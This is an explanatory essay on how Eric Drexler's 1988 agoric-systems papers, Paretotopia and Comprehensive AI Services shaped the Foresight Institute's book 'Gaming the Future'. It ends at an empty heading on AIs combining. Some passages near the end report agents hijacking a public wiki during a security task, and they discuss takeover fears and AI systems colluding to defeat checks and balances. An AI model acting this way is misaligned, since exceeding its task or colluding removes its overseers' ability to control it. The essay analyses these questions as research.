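# Eric Drexler's influence on "Gaming the Future" and the Foresight Institute's work on AI security and cooperation

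## The people, the book and the 1988 papers on markets in software

*Gaming the Future* is a book about how people, institutions and artificial intelligences could share a world without any one of them taking it over. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, published it in 2022. By its own account, the institute began in 1986 alongside *Engines of Creation*, a popular book in which the engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. Drexler co-founded the institute to pursue the book's two concerns, what such technologies could do for people and how to avoid the accidents and abuses they might bring.

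Allison Duettmann, Foresight's chief executive, wrote *Gaming the Future* with Christine Peterson and Mark S. Miller. Peterson co-founded the institute and is a past president. Miller is a computer scientist who helped design the early hypertext system Xanadu and later founded the software company Agoric. Drexler is not a co-author. The book's central principle is voluntary cooperation, meaning interaction that each party is free to refuse.

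The text exists in three versions. Chapters were online by July 2022, when Bayesian Investor wrote a critical response to them, *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022). The printed edition, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson's *Gaming the Future* (2022), came out the same year. In October 2024, Duettmann began posting a "much simplified" version to the forum LessWrong, also titled *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024). In it she asks the same three questions as the printed book, which are how civilisation can cooperate better, how it can defend itself better, and how it can do both in light of AI.

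The online chapters seem to have changed since 2022. Chapter 9, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, discusses an experiment by De Witt and colleagues on hidden messages between AI systems, which is more recent than the printed book. The chapter's online wording may therefore differ from the printed version.

### The evidence of influence

The plainest evidence of Drexler's influence is in the acknowledgements, which Duettmann carried over from the earlier book. The authors state there that Miller originally worked out the key ideas of Paretotopia with Drexler. Paretotopia is Drexler's name for a future that greatly benefits nearly everyone and so can win broad support. When a reader asked online what Drexler thinks of Foresight, Duettmann replied that this was a question for Drexler, but that the institute's community remained excited about his work on molecular nanotechnology, Paretotopian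 goal alignment, Comprehensive AI Services (a model of advanced AI as many bounded services) and the Open Agency Architecture (a later proposal for building AI systems from parts with separate roles). The authors also quote *Engines of Creation* to describe the future they hope for in Foresight Institute's *Overview*, the online chapter 2.

Still, "influence" is a slightly misleading word here, because Miller co-wrote both *Gaming the Future* and, with Drexler, the three papers on markets in software published in 1988. In Foresight Institute's *Fireside chat with Mark Miller @ Vision Weekend US 2024* (2025), Miller dated the start of the work on those papers to 1983, three years before *Engines of Creation*. Duettmann, who was interviewing him, presented *Gaming the Future* as the result of returning to the papers with Peterson. In the acknowledgements of *Markets and Computation* (1988),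 Miller and Drexler thank Peterson and Foresight among many others, but for ideas they thank "most especially" the economist Friedrich Hayek. An idea that appears in both the papers and the book may therefore be Drexler's, Miller's or Hayek's, and ideas about prices and dispersed knowledge are usually Hayek's.

### Property rights for programs

Agoric, Miller's company, keeps the three papers on its website. *Markets and Computation* makes the general proposal. *Incentive Engineering*, with Drexler as first author, gives algorithms for allocating a machine's processor and memory. *Comparative Ecology* compares markets with other evolving systems, such as biological ones.

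Miller and Drexler use the term "agoric system" (*agora* is Greek for a marketplace) for software whose parts own, buy and sell computing resources and services. They call these parts "objects". An object can be a few lines of code or an entire running database, but it must interact with other objects only by sending messages.

Miller and Drexler's argument starts with early software, in which any routine could alter any piece of data, so bugs appeared whenever one routine changed something another relied on. Object-oriented programming solved this with encapsulation, which means that each object keeps its data to itself and no other object can read or change them directly. Miller and Drexler take a passage in which Hayek defends property because it gives each person a known range for making decisions, replace the individual with "object", and find that the passage still makes sense. They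 conclude that computer science "has reinvented the notion of property rights". Their case rests on knowledge, because a programmer who knows that nobody else can touch certain data can plan around that fact. It does not rest on fairness to software, and they add that simple programs have no moral claim to freedom or dignity.

Encapsulation protects what is inside an object. A second mechanism, which Miller and Drexler call capability security and programmers now usually call object-capability security, governs which objects can reach one another at all. Object A can gain access to object B in only three ways:

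- A's creator already had access to B and built A with it.
- Some object that already has access to B sends that access to A in a message.
- A creates B.

If a mail program starts a spell-checker and gives it one draft letter, the spell-checker can read that draft but can't open the address book or the network connection. However clever or malicious its code is, it can't reach them because nothing with access to them has passed that access on.

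Such protection has to sit at the bottom of the system, and the reason is neat. Any ordinary programming language can imitate any other, so it might seem that one could write a secure language on top of an insecure one. But security consists of things that programs are unable to do, and adding a layer on top takes no abilities away from the layer below. Programs inside the new layer would be safe from one another. A program outside it could ignore the layer and "wreak havoc" on everything within. (This is also why the book's authors put so much weight on seL4, an operating-system core with a mathematical proof of correctness.)

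### Auctions, rent and the price of remembering

So far this is good engineering described in economic terms. It becomes an actual market when objects own processor time and memory as well as data.

A round-robin scheduler, a common way to share a processor, gives every process an equal turn. With four processes, each gets a quarter of the processor's time. If one of them starts six copies of itself, it and its copies get seven tenths, and the other three processes get a tenth each. Miller and Drexler point out that this makes the processor a commons, because every program gains by taking more time, which slows the others, and nobody has a reason to hold back. This matters a great deal when the programs belong to strangers, but hardly at all when the machine serves one owner.

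In *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, Drexler and Miller (1988) instead propose auctioning every slice of processor time. But a process that bids too low never runs, so it cannot raise its bid, a problem they compare to auctioning wake-up pills to a sleeping crowd. Their solution is to put each bid on an "escalator" that raises it automatically at a fixed rate. A bid that starts at *b* and rises at rate *r* reaches *b* + *r* × *t* after waiting for time *t*. The highest bidder gets the slice and pays the second-highest bid. Under this rule, the best bid is what the time is worth to the bidder, so there is no reason to guess what others will offer.

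If the price holds steady at 10 units a slice and a process keeps re-entering its bid at zero on an escalator that climbs 2 units a slice, it will win roughly every fifth slice. A faster escalator gets the process quicker service at a higher average price. The auction house also caps opening bids. Once a bid on the fastest escalator has climbed past the cap, no newcomer can get ahead of it, so every process that can pay will eventually run. When all processes use the simplest strategy, a zero bid on the fastest escalator, the result is a round-robin again, except that flooding the machine with copies now costs money.

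Drexler and Miller propose charging rent for memory. Landlords own storage and set the rent by auction. Objects in frequent use pay out of their fees, those needed only rarely charge their clients a retainer, and any object that cannot pay loses its space. Eviction therefore serves as "garbage collection", the clearing away of data that nothing uses any more. It also removes rings of useless objects spread across several companies' machines, each pointing to the next, which conventional methods handle badly. A conventional algorithm may have to gather the objects on one machine to detect such a ring, which means handing private data to a company that the data's owner has no reason to trust. Under the rent scheme, the objects in the ring earn nothing and cannot pay, so they are evicted without having to be gathered in one place.

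Retainers also create problems, because clients can collude or free-ride. Suppose three clients split a rent of 30 units equally, paying 10 each. If two of them reach the object through a single go-between, the object sees only two clients and charges each 15, so the two who share the go-between pay 7.50 each. Each client would also prefer to let the others pay the whole rent. Drexler and Miller respond by treating the retainer as an investment. The object adds a surcharge to every later use and pays it out as dividends to the clients who kept it in memory. This requires an estimate of future use, which clients have an incentive to distort. Drexler and Miller write that meeting all their constraints at once "proves to be difficult", and they offer the algorithms as a starting point for the market to replace.

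Once prices exist, small decisions become arithmetic. Should a program store a result or work it out afresh each time? The rule in *Markets and Computation* is to store it when

storage cost < request rate × cost of recomputing.

If a result is requested 5 times an hour and each recomputation costs 2 units, recomputing it costs 10 units an hour. When storage costs 6 units an hour, the program should keep the result, which saves 4 units an hour. When storage costs 12, the program should drop it. If processor time then becomes more expensive and each recomputation costs 3 units, recomputing costs 15 units an hour, so the result is worth storing even at 12. The programmer writes the rule once, and no central planner has to know these figures because prices reflect conditions in the rest of the machine. This applies Hayek's argument for markets to computer memory.

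Miller and Drexler propose that a simple object could survive among shrewd and possibly hostile traders by delegating to business agents, which are specialised objects shared by many clients. One of their examples is the lookup table, which programmers can build in half a dozen ways, each suited to different uses. A program would request a table from an agent, and the agent would choose a design, monitor how the program used it and switch designs when usage or prices changed. A program that was already running could then start using a newly invented design.

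Agents need a way to tell good suppliers from bad. Blacklists fail wherever a cheat can easily take a new name, so Miller and Drexler expect buyers to look instead for suppliers who have earned a good reputation. A newcomer can earn some trust at once by posting a cash bond that it forfeits if the work is bad. Reputation services could buy from suppliers anonymously, as restaurant critics do. Miller and Drexler also briefly mention a "Pareto-preferred compiler", which would merge several objects' code only if some gained and none lost.

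### From an intelligent society to an aligned one

A section of the same paper, "The marketplace of mind", contains an early form of the book's largest claim. Miller and Drexler write that an agoric system can be built without artificial intelligence, but that such a system might speed up AI development, because people could earn money by putting their knowledge into objects that sell services. They also argue that this kind of market would itself be intelligent, in the sense that society is. Arguably, they write, "the most intelligent system now known is human society as a whole". To the objection that committees and crowds are stupid, they reply that people have intestines as well as brains, and that nobody judges a person's intelligence by the intestines.

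They define intelligence as the range of goals a system can achieve for whoever sets them, and how quickly and efficiently it does so. This lets them call society intelligent even though its members have goals and society as a whole typically doesn't.

The book keeps nearly all of this. In *Skim the Manual*, the second LessWrong chapter, Duettmann (2025) repeats a thought experiment from the 1988 papers, in which someone passes problems and rewards through a window into a box. A box of algae and fish solves very few problems, one containing a clever person solves more, and one containing an industrial civilisation solves far more. In the online chapter 9, the Foresight Institute authors call civilisation "already a superintelligence that is aligned with human interests". In their last footnote they restate the 1988 position on goals in newer vocabulary, adding that civilisation has no utility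 function, that is, no single scale on which it ranks all outcomes.

The part about being "aligned with human interests" is new. *Markets and Computation* comes closest when it says that consumer choice can make computational markets serve human purposes, but that is a hope about future software, not a judgment about history. The box test doesn't establish this alignment either, because it measures what a system can do for whoever controls the rewards without specifying who that is.

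In the Foresight Institute conversation, Miller said that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had provoked him into starting the work that led to *Gaming the Future*. He stressed that he was describing his own reaction. He took *Superintelligence* to be a story about a singleton, a single agent or power that dominates the world, followed by advice on giving it the right goals. He found this totalitarian. He also thought the problem was an old one, because people have lived for millennia among institutions, which he saw as powerful entities with minds unlike theirs.

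According to the Foresight Institute's summary of a talk on 2 May 2018, *Civilization as relevant superintelligence* (2018), people may not yet know how to align artificial general intelligence with their goals, but they have experience in aligning organisations. By November, the book's three authors, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, had published a joint paper. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2018) starts with James Madison's remark that men would need no government if they were angels. Chapter 9 of *Gaming the Future* develops the point by describing Madison's problem as one of alignment, which he answered by dividing power. The authors want the same for AI, in a multipolar world where many powers, human and artificial, hold each other in check.

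They argue that civilisation is aligned because its interactions increasingly leave each party better off by its own standards. They reason that people tend to consent only to what they expect to benefit them, and that civilisation has shifted over centuries from force towards consent. As evidence, Duettmann cites falling violence and the decline of extreme poverty, from about nine people in ten in 1820 to about one in ten in 2015.

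The figures are striking, but they would look much the same if science or stronger states were the main cause. Miller's own account of history also counts against treating alignment as a general property of civilisation. In the Foresight Institute conversation, he said that large institutions were mostly tools of oppression until a few hundred years ago, and he credited the change to particular inventions such as the rule of law, the separation of powers and double-entry bookkeeping. If he is right, only some societies have achieved alignment, in some centuries, and they could lose it.

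The book's idea of voluntary action comes from software. In the Foresight Institute overview, a voluntary action is one that depends only on a player's "internal logic", and Duettmann uses the same phrase for an object answering a request. This creates a deeper difficulty, because Miller and Drexler's 1988 paper had already listed two relevant differences between computational and human markets. Activity inside a computer need not produce pollution or any other effect on parties that have not consented, and a computer can make its rules impossible to break, whereas the law can only punish people afterwards. Human society lacks both features, so one cannot conclude that "nobody was harmed" from the fact that "everybody consented".

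*Gaming the Future* acknowledges some of this. It attributes the atrocities that people commit against animals to the lack of any voluntary framework between species, which amounts to saying that civilisation is aligned with those who can refuse. *Iterate the Game*, the last chapter of the Foresight Institute's online version, grants that the meaning of "voluntarism" itself emerges from negotiation. Whether an exchange counts as voluntary then depends on which rights the parties hold, and so on who took part in settling those rights. I think the claim that civilisation is aligned still has some content, but it is much weaker than the claim it grew out of, that civilisation is intelligent.

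### Why nobody had built one

Miller and Drexler took the absence of agoric systems as possible evidence against them, since someone might be expected to have already built a market in software if the idea were good and fairly obvious. They explained the absence partly by a lack of urgent need, because better programming tools kept extending what one person, or a few people who trusted each other, could manage. In a small system, the bookkeeping overhead also outweighs the market's savings. They suspected that culture played a part too, because the big research networks served universities and government, where people who wrote useful software earned reputation instead of fees. They expected all this to change as systems grew larger and more open.

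The explanation is reasonable but hard to refute, because any system without a market can be called still too small. Later developments support only part of the proposal. In 1988 the authors knew of no secure way to share a currency among mutually untrusted machines without a trusted bank. Blockchains, which arrived two decades later, provide one. They also run smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, and Miller's company builds a platform for such contracts. Cloud providers now rent out processors and memory by use, and users pay for access to a good deal of software that runs on remote machines, much as the authors foresaw.

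The buyers in those markets, however, are people and firms. The later work that Agoric lists beside the 1988 papers covers smart contracts, object-capability security and formal proofs about both. None of the titles is about processor auctions or rent for memory. In an ordinary computer, a central scheduler still allocates processor time.

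## Changes that leave nobody worse off: Drexler's Paretotopia and the book's Paretotropism

A change is Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off, each by its own standards. The term is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. This test doesn't require comparing one party's gain with another's, so people who disagree about nearly everything can still use it. The drawback is that a single loser disqualifies a change, however small the loss and however many people gain.

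Miller and Drexler applied the idea in 1988 with their "Pareto-preferred compiler". In an agoric system, a program built from several people's components has to keep accounts while it runs, because each component earns money for a different owner. A compiler could make the code faster by merging the components and removing the bookkeeping, but it would then lose track of exactly who had earned what. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler argue that the compiler need only guarantee that some component gains and none loses. Suppose two components earn 6 and 4 units per run, and merging them saves 2. There are now 12 units to share, and any split from 8 and 4 to 6 and 6 leaves neither worse off. The components accept the merger because they expect such a result, although they can still bargain over the extra 2 units.

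Thirty years later, Drexler applied much the same reasoning to rival states: when the total grows, the exact split matters less.

### A thousand times as much

In the London talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asked what would happen to conflict over resources if AI and automation multiplied them a thousandfold. Drexler restated the argument in an August 2024 essay of the same name for the newsletter *AI Prospects*.

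The first premise is that resources may grow enormously, and that decision-makers can see this coming. The second is that each additional unit is worth less to its owner than the one before. Drexler models this with a logarithm, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. The third is that trying to take everything provokes resistance and may fail. Drexler concludes that each party should care more about securing a reasonable share than about fighting for the whole.

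Whether an unequal split leaves someone worse off depends on how much the total grows. Suppose two parties each hold half of 1 unit. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other is left with 0.15 units, less than a third of what it had. If the total grows to 1,000, the same split leaves the other party with 100 units, 200 times what it started with.

If value is the base-10 logarithm of holdings, an even split of the 1,000 units gains each party 3.0, and taking everything gains 3.3. Suppose a fight uses up no resources and the loser keeps its original half unit. Fighting is then worthwhile only for a party with more than a 91% chance of winning, compared with 50% if value is proportional to holdings. The table gives the threshold for other amounts of growth.

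| Growth in total resources | Threshold if value is logarithmic | Threshold if value is proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (roughly one ordinary year) | 51% | 50% |
| 50% | 58% | 50% |
| Doubling | 63% | 50% |
| Thousandfold | 91% | 50% |

So the second premise carries the conclusion. Without diminishing value, a thousandfold expansion does nothing to discourage a costless fight. (A destructive war is another matter. If it ruins half of the 1,000 units, even a certain winner ends up with no more than an even split would have given it, whatever the shape of the value curve.)

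On the logarithmic scale used for diminishing value, going from half of the total to all of it is worth 0.3 whether the total is 1 unit or 1,000. Growth therefore leaves the gain from taking everything unchanged but increases how much there is to lose by trying. This is why Drexler insists in a footnote to the essay that decision-makers must in effect face a single choice about the whole expansion. If the thousandfold growth arrived as ten doublings, with a fresh chance to fight over each, the threshold would be 63% every time.

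Drexler thinks the logarithm, if anything, overstates how much rich people value further gains, since most people on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling that income than about receiving $200 million instead of $100 million. That seems right for personal consumption, but it is less clear for a government, or for anyone whose projects can use whatever resources they get.

### Rank and power

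A party that cares only about its share of the total gains nothing from an even split, because it already had half. If fighting involves no losses, that party does better to fight whenever its chance of winning is above 50%, however much resources grow. Drexler gives a partial answer in the talk, where he says that abundance could end poverty while leaving everyone's relative wealth as it is, with billionaires building starships and the global poor having orbital spacecraft. This should satisfy people who want to keep their place, but not those who want to overtake someone.

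Power over others is harder still, and Drexler concedes in the essay that the value people place on it "remains problematic". Power also matters to parties with no wish to dominate anyone, because a tenth of an enormous total is worth having only if whoever holds the other nine tenths can't take it. Drexler writes that defences can be stable even when resources are very unequal, but leaves the detailed case for another occasion. The worked example depends on this claim, since it assumes that each party keeps what it agrees to.

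Abundance might also weaken agreement about what counts as a gain. According to *Convergence and Compromise*, people with different theories of well-being now agree on goods such as health because these serve many ends. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will pursue their ultimate ends, and a life designed for maximum pleasure may look steadily worse to someone who cares about satisfying preferences. Drexler's argument can still hold if the parties can live apart and use their own shares as they like, but not if they also mind how the others live.

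### A destination and a direction

Drexler's Paretotopia is a region of possible outcomes in which all parties gain greatly. The essay relaxes the strict definition so that almost everyone must be better off and almost no one worse off. Some relaxation is unavoidable, because nearly any large change will make somebody among billions of people worse off. But those few then have a reason to resist the change.

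Paretotopia is a goal for rivals to discuss in advance and then pursue. In the talk, Drexler says that the technologies policymakers find credible do not overlap with those that physics and engineering make realistic. He proposes starting with milder assumptions that officials will entertain, such as very cheap solar power, and using unofficial diplomacy to work out which policies the American military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor could all accept. Draft agreements would then be ready when events discredit business as usual.

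The book's term, Paretotropism, resembles Drexler's Paretotopia but means something different. Plants show phototropism when they grow towards light, and "Gaming the Future" describes civilisation as growing in a similar way towards states that are better for everyone, without anyone having to agree on where it is going. Duettmann explains the mechanism with three neighbours. Alice has a cow, Bob has fruit and Carole has grain. Barter works only when two people happen to want each other's goods, but money lets the three complete a three-way exchange as separate sales. Each sale leaves both sides better off, and many such sales together give civilisation its direction.

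One reason to prefer a direction to a destination is that people's descendants may want different things, so a destination that everyone approves today may suit few of those descendants. In *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, at a Foresight seminar that accompanied the book's draft, the economist Robin Hanson discussed how values change over time, and Miller followed with strategies of voluntary cooperation.

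Moving step by step can get stuck, because everyone may prefer some distant state while every first step towards it hurts somebody. In an example Duettmann takes from the blogger Scott Alexander, students seek prestigious colleges because employers hire from them, employers hire from them because those hires are easy to defend, and colleges pursue prestige because students want it. None of them gains by changing alone. The book proposes better tools for binding commitments and new institutions that compete with the old ones. Duettmann points to the Thiel Fellowship, which persuades promising students to leave good universities for an entrepreneurial programme with its own prestige.

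*Exploring Cooperation*, an essay series on the history of cooperation, separates two questions, whether there is a state that nearly everyone would find tremendously better and whether people can get there. Drexler's thousandfold example bears mainly on the first question and the book mainly on the second. The Foresight Institute hasn't always kept the two apart. In its announcement for the *Gaming the Future Book Club*, it promises "Paretotropian futures", applying the book's term for a direction of change to an end state.

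### Pressure between states and the fear of a takeover

Drexler returned to rivalry between great powers in *Coercive Cooperation* (2025). Each of two states either cooperates on mutual defence or seeks to dominate. If both cooperate, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, each faces a gamble that Drexler writes as "±100?". The gap between 95 and 100 is small because of the earlier argument about abundance, although Drexler grants in a footnote that this may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary".

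Drexler writes that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate. The confidence matters most, because without it these numbers form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does. Domination yields 100 against a cooperative rival, while cooperation yields 95. If the rival seeks domination, cooperating yields −100, while competing for domination at even odds averages zero. If verification lets each state notice the other's bid for domination in time to match it, neither can get an uncontested 100. Each must then choose between a safe 95 and a gamble that is better on average only if the chance of winning is above 97.5%.

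Drexler expects ignorance, military habit and distrust to keep states from seeing this option, so he argues that a state that does see it should put pressure on the other. Here he borrows conflict theorist Thomas Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. A threat is a promise to punish, which the other side may not believe. A warning describes what will happen anyway, such as the danger an unrestrained arms race poses to both sides, so it needs no special credibility.

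Warnings fit the book's principle well enough, because they leave the other party free to refuse. But Drexler treats refusal as a sign of possible hostile intent if the refusing state understands the offer, and the state that made the offer would naturally respond by arming faster. He also accepts that threats will remain available. The route to the outcome therefore isn't voluntary, even though the outcome may be Pareto-preferred. Duettmann allows some exceptions to voluntarism but maintains that there is often a voluntary way to reach the same gain. Drexler would probably reply that states in an arms race may not have time to find it.

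In its chapter on AI, "Gaming the Future" gives its own account of how such a race could end badly. It describes first-strike instability, in which each side has a reason to attack first because it expects something worse if it waits. If one side seems about to take over the world with AI, the others have reason to destroy it first, and several of them have nuclear weapons. They have this reason even if the takeover is impossible, as long as they believe it could happen.

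This reverses the calculation about abundance. In the worked example, fighting was the better choice only with a chance of winning above 91%, because the alternative was an even split. A party that expects its rival to take all the gains anyway gives up nothing by fighting, so if the fight itself causes it no losses, any chance of winning is enough to make fighting the better choice.

Deterrence works by making war look worse than waiting, so it is weaker when waiting could bring permanent subjection, which is close to the worst thing it could bring. This limits the force of the objection that real wars are destructive and that fear of retaliation kept the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other through decades of mutual suspicion. The argument also counts against plans for a benevolent singleton, because rivals would have to act before they could find out whether it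 was benevolent.

### Does "voluntary" mean harmless?

In the overview, the Foresight Institute authors claim only that voluntary interactions move civilisation in Pareto-preferred directions "as a rule of thumb". Peter McCluskey, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, tested that rule in 2022 with cases where the meaning of "voluntary" is unclear.

Some Amish communities object to bright colours on their horse-drawn buggies, while governments want the buggies to carry orange safety triangles. The Amish can say that the state is forcing a symbol on them, and other drivers can say that they never agreed to share a dark road with a vehicle they can't see. McCluskey suspects that which side is right depends on whether roads are property or a commons, and that the best choice varies with population density and culture.

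The book's reply is to settle such rules at the smallest workable scale. Duettmann describes villages in the Swiss Valais where everyone may draw water from a shared stream in return for a few days of maintenance each year. A county and its Amish residents might likewise agree on lanterns or white reflective tape. But people must settle who holds which rights before voluntary exchange can begin. Somebody must still decide what happens if the county and its Amish residents fail to agree, and that default shapes the bargain.

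McCluskey's second case is waste heat. Every AI gives off some, which hardly matters today, but enough AIs could make the Earth too warm for much biological life, even if every transaction among them were voluntary. Miller and Drexler had noted in 1988 that activity inside a computational market need not pollute, but the machines that run the market are in the physical world everyone shares. One can reply that heat is a form of trespass, and that AIs should pay for it or stay under a limit, as people sometimes require of other polluters. This requires humans to hold a right to a cool planet and to be able to enforce it against a very large number of emitters, each of which does almost no harm.

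McCluskey also asks why powerful AIs would follow the rule at all. People benefit from voluntary cooperation with one another, but they still spay cats without consent. *Gaming the Future* answers that voluntarism is a Schelling point, a rule people converge on because each expects the others to. A player who makes an exception weakens a norm that also protects that player. This argument is persuasive among rough equals. But spaying cats has set no precedent for spaying people, and AIs that are good at judging complicated rules could similarly exclude humans from the norm without weakening it among themselves.

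### Would stronger AIs still trade with people?

The authors' remaining argument is that even if AIs eventually outdo people at everything, which they accept may happen, both sides can still gain from trade because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 designs or 10 meals, and a person can produce 1 design or 1 meal. To make a meal, the AI gives up 10 designs, while the person gives up only 1. If the AI trades 5 designs for a meal, it ends up with 5 more designs than if it had made the meal itself, and the person ends up with 4 more than if they had spent the hour designing.

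The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the AI's hours are scarce. Miller and Drexler noted in 1988 that software workforces, unlike human ones, can grow almost instantly by copying. If running another copy for an hour costs the equivalent of 2 designs, the AI's owner can get 10 meals for 2 designs and won't pay a person much more than a fifth of a design per meal. The person may still gain by selling at that price, because some income is better than none, and yet be unable to live on it. When costs differ, comparative advantage guarantees that some prices benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them provides a living wage.

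Trade also has costs, and *Markets and Computation* already explains that accounting and negotiation can cancel out the benefit of small transactions. McCluskey wonders whether AIs will hesitate to deal with a human who once missed a deadline by five seconds, and expects general-purpose AI agents to stop relying on human employers, much as modern people rarely worry about being rejected by foragers. Comparative advantage also gives a strong party no reason to buy something if taking it would be cheaper.

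The best reply is that people need not live by selling their labour. They own land, companies and computers, and could live on rent and dividends while AIs did the work. The book's authors come close to this reply when they suggest strengthening humanity's position instead of weakening AI, partly by enhancing people with the same technologies. But the reply holds only if humans, or AIs acting for them, can still defend their property rights.

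## Many AI systems in place of one: services, checks and balances, and collusion

Drexler and *Gaming the Future* both argue that people should not rely on a single supreme AI with the right values to defend their property rights. But Drexler wants AI systems that do a job and stop, while *Gaming the Future* predicts that AIs will have lasting aims of their own and proposes having them hold each other in check.

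### Intelligence as a range of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from the systems that engineers build. Drexler describes AI systems by the services they perform, whereas most earlier writing on superintelligence had pictured a mind with goals for the future of the world. Practical services have a task, a budget and an end point. For example, a translation system that knew chemistry, history and human motives would translate better than one that knew only grammar, so there is good reason to give it superhuman knowledge. It would still just take in one text and put out another, and training it for efficiency as well as quality would discourage any computation that didn't serve the translation.

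This is a reply to the instrumental convergence argument, that a wide range of goals give a capable agent reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Drexler recalls a conversation around 1990 in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky noted that even a goal as narrow as playing the best possible chess could lead a machine to turn everything within reach into chess computers. Drexler answers that the argument holds only for goals of indefinite scope and duration, whereas a chess program with ten seconds to choose a move gains nothing from a plan that takes a year.

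The fear of a single dominant AI also rests on the idea that one system might rewrite itself, get better at doing so, and outpace everyone else. Drexler offers an alternative, arguing that AI research consists of human tasks, so if AI comes to automate all human tasks, it will automate AI research too. These tasks are bounded jobs such as proposing a network design, tuning its settings or testing the result. Each improvement can therefore help produce the next very quickly without any system modifying itself. The improvements go into a shared technology base, and people can set its direction and monitor its products without taking part in each step and slowing the process down.

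This process leads to Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a range of services that becomes general because it includes the service of developing new ones. CAIS can still include agents. In a 2018 talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described them as useful products, with self-driving cars as the obvious case. He also considered the hard case of military planning, and argued that commanders would want a choice of plans with different trade-offs because they would not want to cede power to a machine that guessed their wishes.

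Drexler was more worried about the people who would use such services. He conceded in the talk that a learning system told to maximise money, with free access to the internet and no checks, could produce "nasty scenarios". CAIS explains why nobody needs to build such a system, but someone still could.

### What the authors borrowed

The AI chapter of "Gaming the Future" quotes Drexler twice. One quotation, about systems that work with people "to provide the service of developing new services", comes almost word for word from his 2018 talk. The chapter also says that today's AI mostly meets particular demands "in bounded time with bounded resources", a phrase from the same talk that it doesn't credit to anyone. Its account of how AI research will automate itself follows the talk too. These borrowings are some of the most direct evidence of Drexler's influence on the book, although he supports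 the services model with principles of modular software, including encapsulation, that he and Miller had already drawn on in 1988.

The other, older quotation comes from *Engines of Creation*, where Drexler argued that since institutions can control institutions, "AI systems can control AI systems". *Gaming the Future* dates this to 1988, but the book appeared in 1986, so Drexler had published the chapter's central idea before he published anything with Miller on agoric systems.

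### A constitution for machines

The authors begin their own argument with doubts about choosing an AI's values. Philosophers have never agreed on what is good, and goals also change over time. Caring for children helped human genes to spread, and parents now love their children for their own sake. The authors expect the same in a vast, specialised economy of AIs, where the AIs come to care about aims that started as means to some task. Nobody could then check every goal in advance.

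The Foresight authors propose to extend the institutions that, in their view, already make civilisation a superintelligence aligned with people. Their model is the US Constitution, which they describe as an early use of the principle of least privilege. It gives officials only the powers their jobs require and sets institutions against each other. Its framers deliberately accepted slower government, and they aimed to prevent tyranny, which is easier than creating a perfect government. If AIs can get what they want only through voluntary cooperation, the Foresight authors conclude, "we need not worry about their goal structure".

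They offer tools from economics for dealings between individual parties. A principal is whoever makes a request, and an agent is whoever carries it out. The principal can select the agent, inspect its internals, allow it only certain actions, explain the request, reward cooperation and monitor the effects. Suppose a company wants an AI system to pay its suppliers. It picks a system with a good record, tests it, and lets it pay only approved accounts up to $5,000. The system could still pay an inflated bill of $4,000 if its developer gets a commission from the supplier, so the company also has to remove the commission or have someone compare the bills with the goods. Each tool can fail, but another may catch an agent that gets past it.

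Inspection is difficult when a developer wants to keep its model secret. The authors suggest that developers could test their models on their own machines against agreed standards and send only the results to outside evaluators. They connect this with "regulatory markets", a term from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. They admit that the privacy technology involved is still far too expensive for large-scale use.

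The constitutional analogy has a weakness that the authors partly acknowledge. Human institutions depend on people feeling shame and being fairly bad at hiding their motives, and AIs may share neither trait. A balance of power also mainly protects those who hold some of it. Slavery continued for more than seventy years under the US Constitution's division of powers. McCluskey makes a related point about differences in ability, which is that a better balance of power among humans does little for chimpanzees.

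*Gaming the Future* treats AIs as "players" with many different goals, so safety depends on the balance among them. Drexler's services need no lasting goals, so the first line of defence is the limit on each task. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* identifies a deep rejection of anthropomorphism as a cornerstone of his outlook, whereas the book's language of players is anthropomorphic. The book uses CAIS to explain why AI might remain a collection of specialists, but then treats those specialists as the kind of ambitious agents that CAIS was meant to make unnecessary. If Drexler is right, the main balance to maintain is among the people who command the services. If he is wrong, people will need the book's balance among AIs, but it will have to work under much harder conditions.

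### General-purpose models in many roles

In 2026, developers use the same large models for many kinds of work, often as agents that write files, run programs and exchange messages over many steps. A reader of the 2019 report could easily have pictured a separate system for each kind of work instead.

Drexler later adapted his proposal to such models as the open agency model. In it, some models propose plans, others criticise them, and agents carry out the selected plan in small steps with a schedule and a budget. One large model could fill every role, as long as the roles stay separate. Others can then read a plan before anyone acts on it, and critics can reject it just because it is badly explained. In the subtitle of his January 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler tells readers that they don't have to trust entities smarter than themselves. In the subtitle of another essay,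 from that June, he adds that in the emerging AI ecosystem even being a generalist "becomes a specialized role".

Drexler always counted agents among the products of CAIS, so their spread doesn't refute it. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, he attributes "responsive agency" to current systems, meaning they apply intelligence to a task when someone prompts them or gives them a role.

Giving AI agents a bounded task does not guarantee that they will use bounded means. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a public wiki, and notes that the agents misbehaved even though they shared the goal of solving a security task. That looks like Minsky's chess machine on a small scale. Commercial demand is another problem, because a person might want an agent with an open-ended instruction to make money for them,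 even if the economy as a whole has no need for one.

One objection raised in an online exchange with Drexler was that either the separate services are too narrow to matter, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. The open agency model more or less accepts that its components may be very capable, and relies on the structure around them. That structure is useless if the planner, the critics and the agents doing the work secretly collude.

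### If the AIs combine

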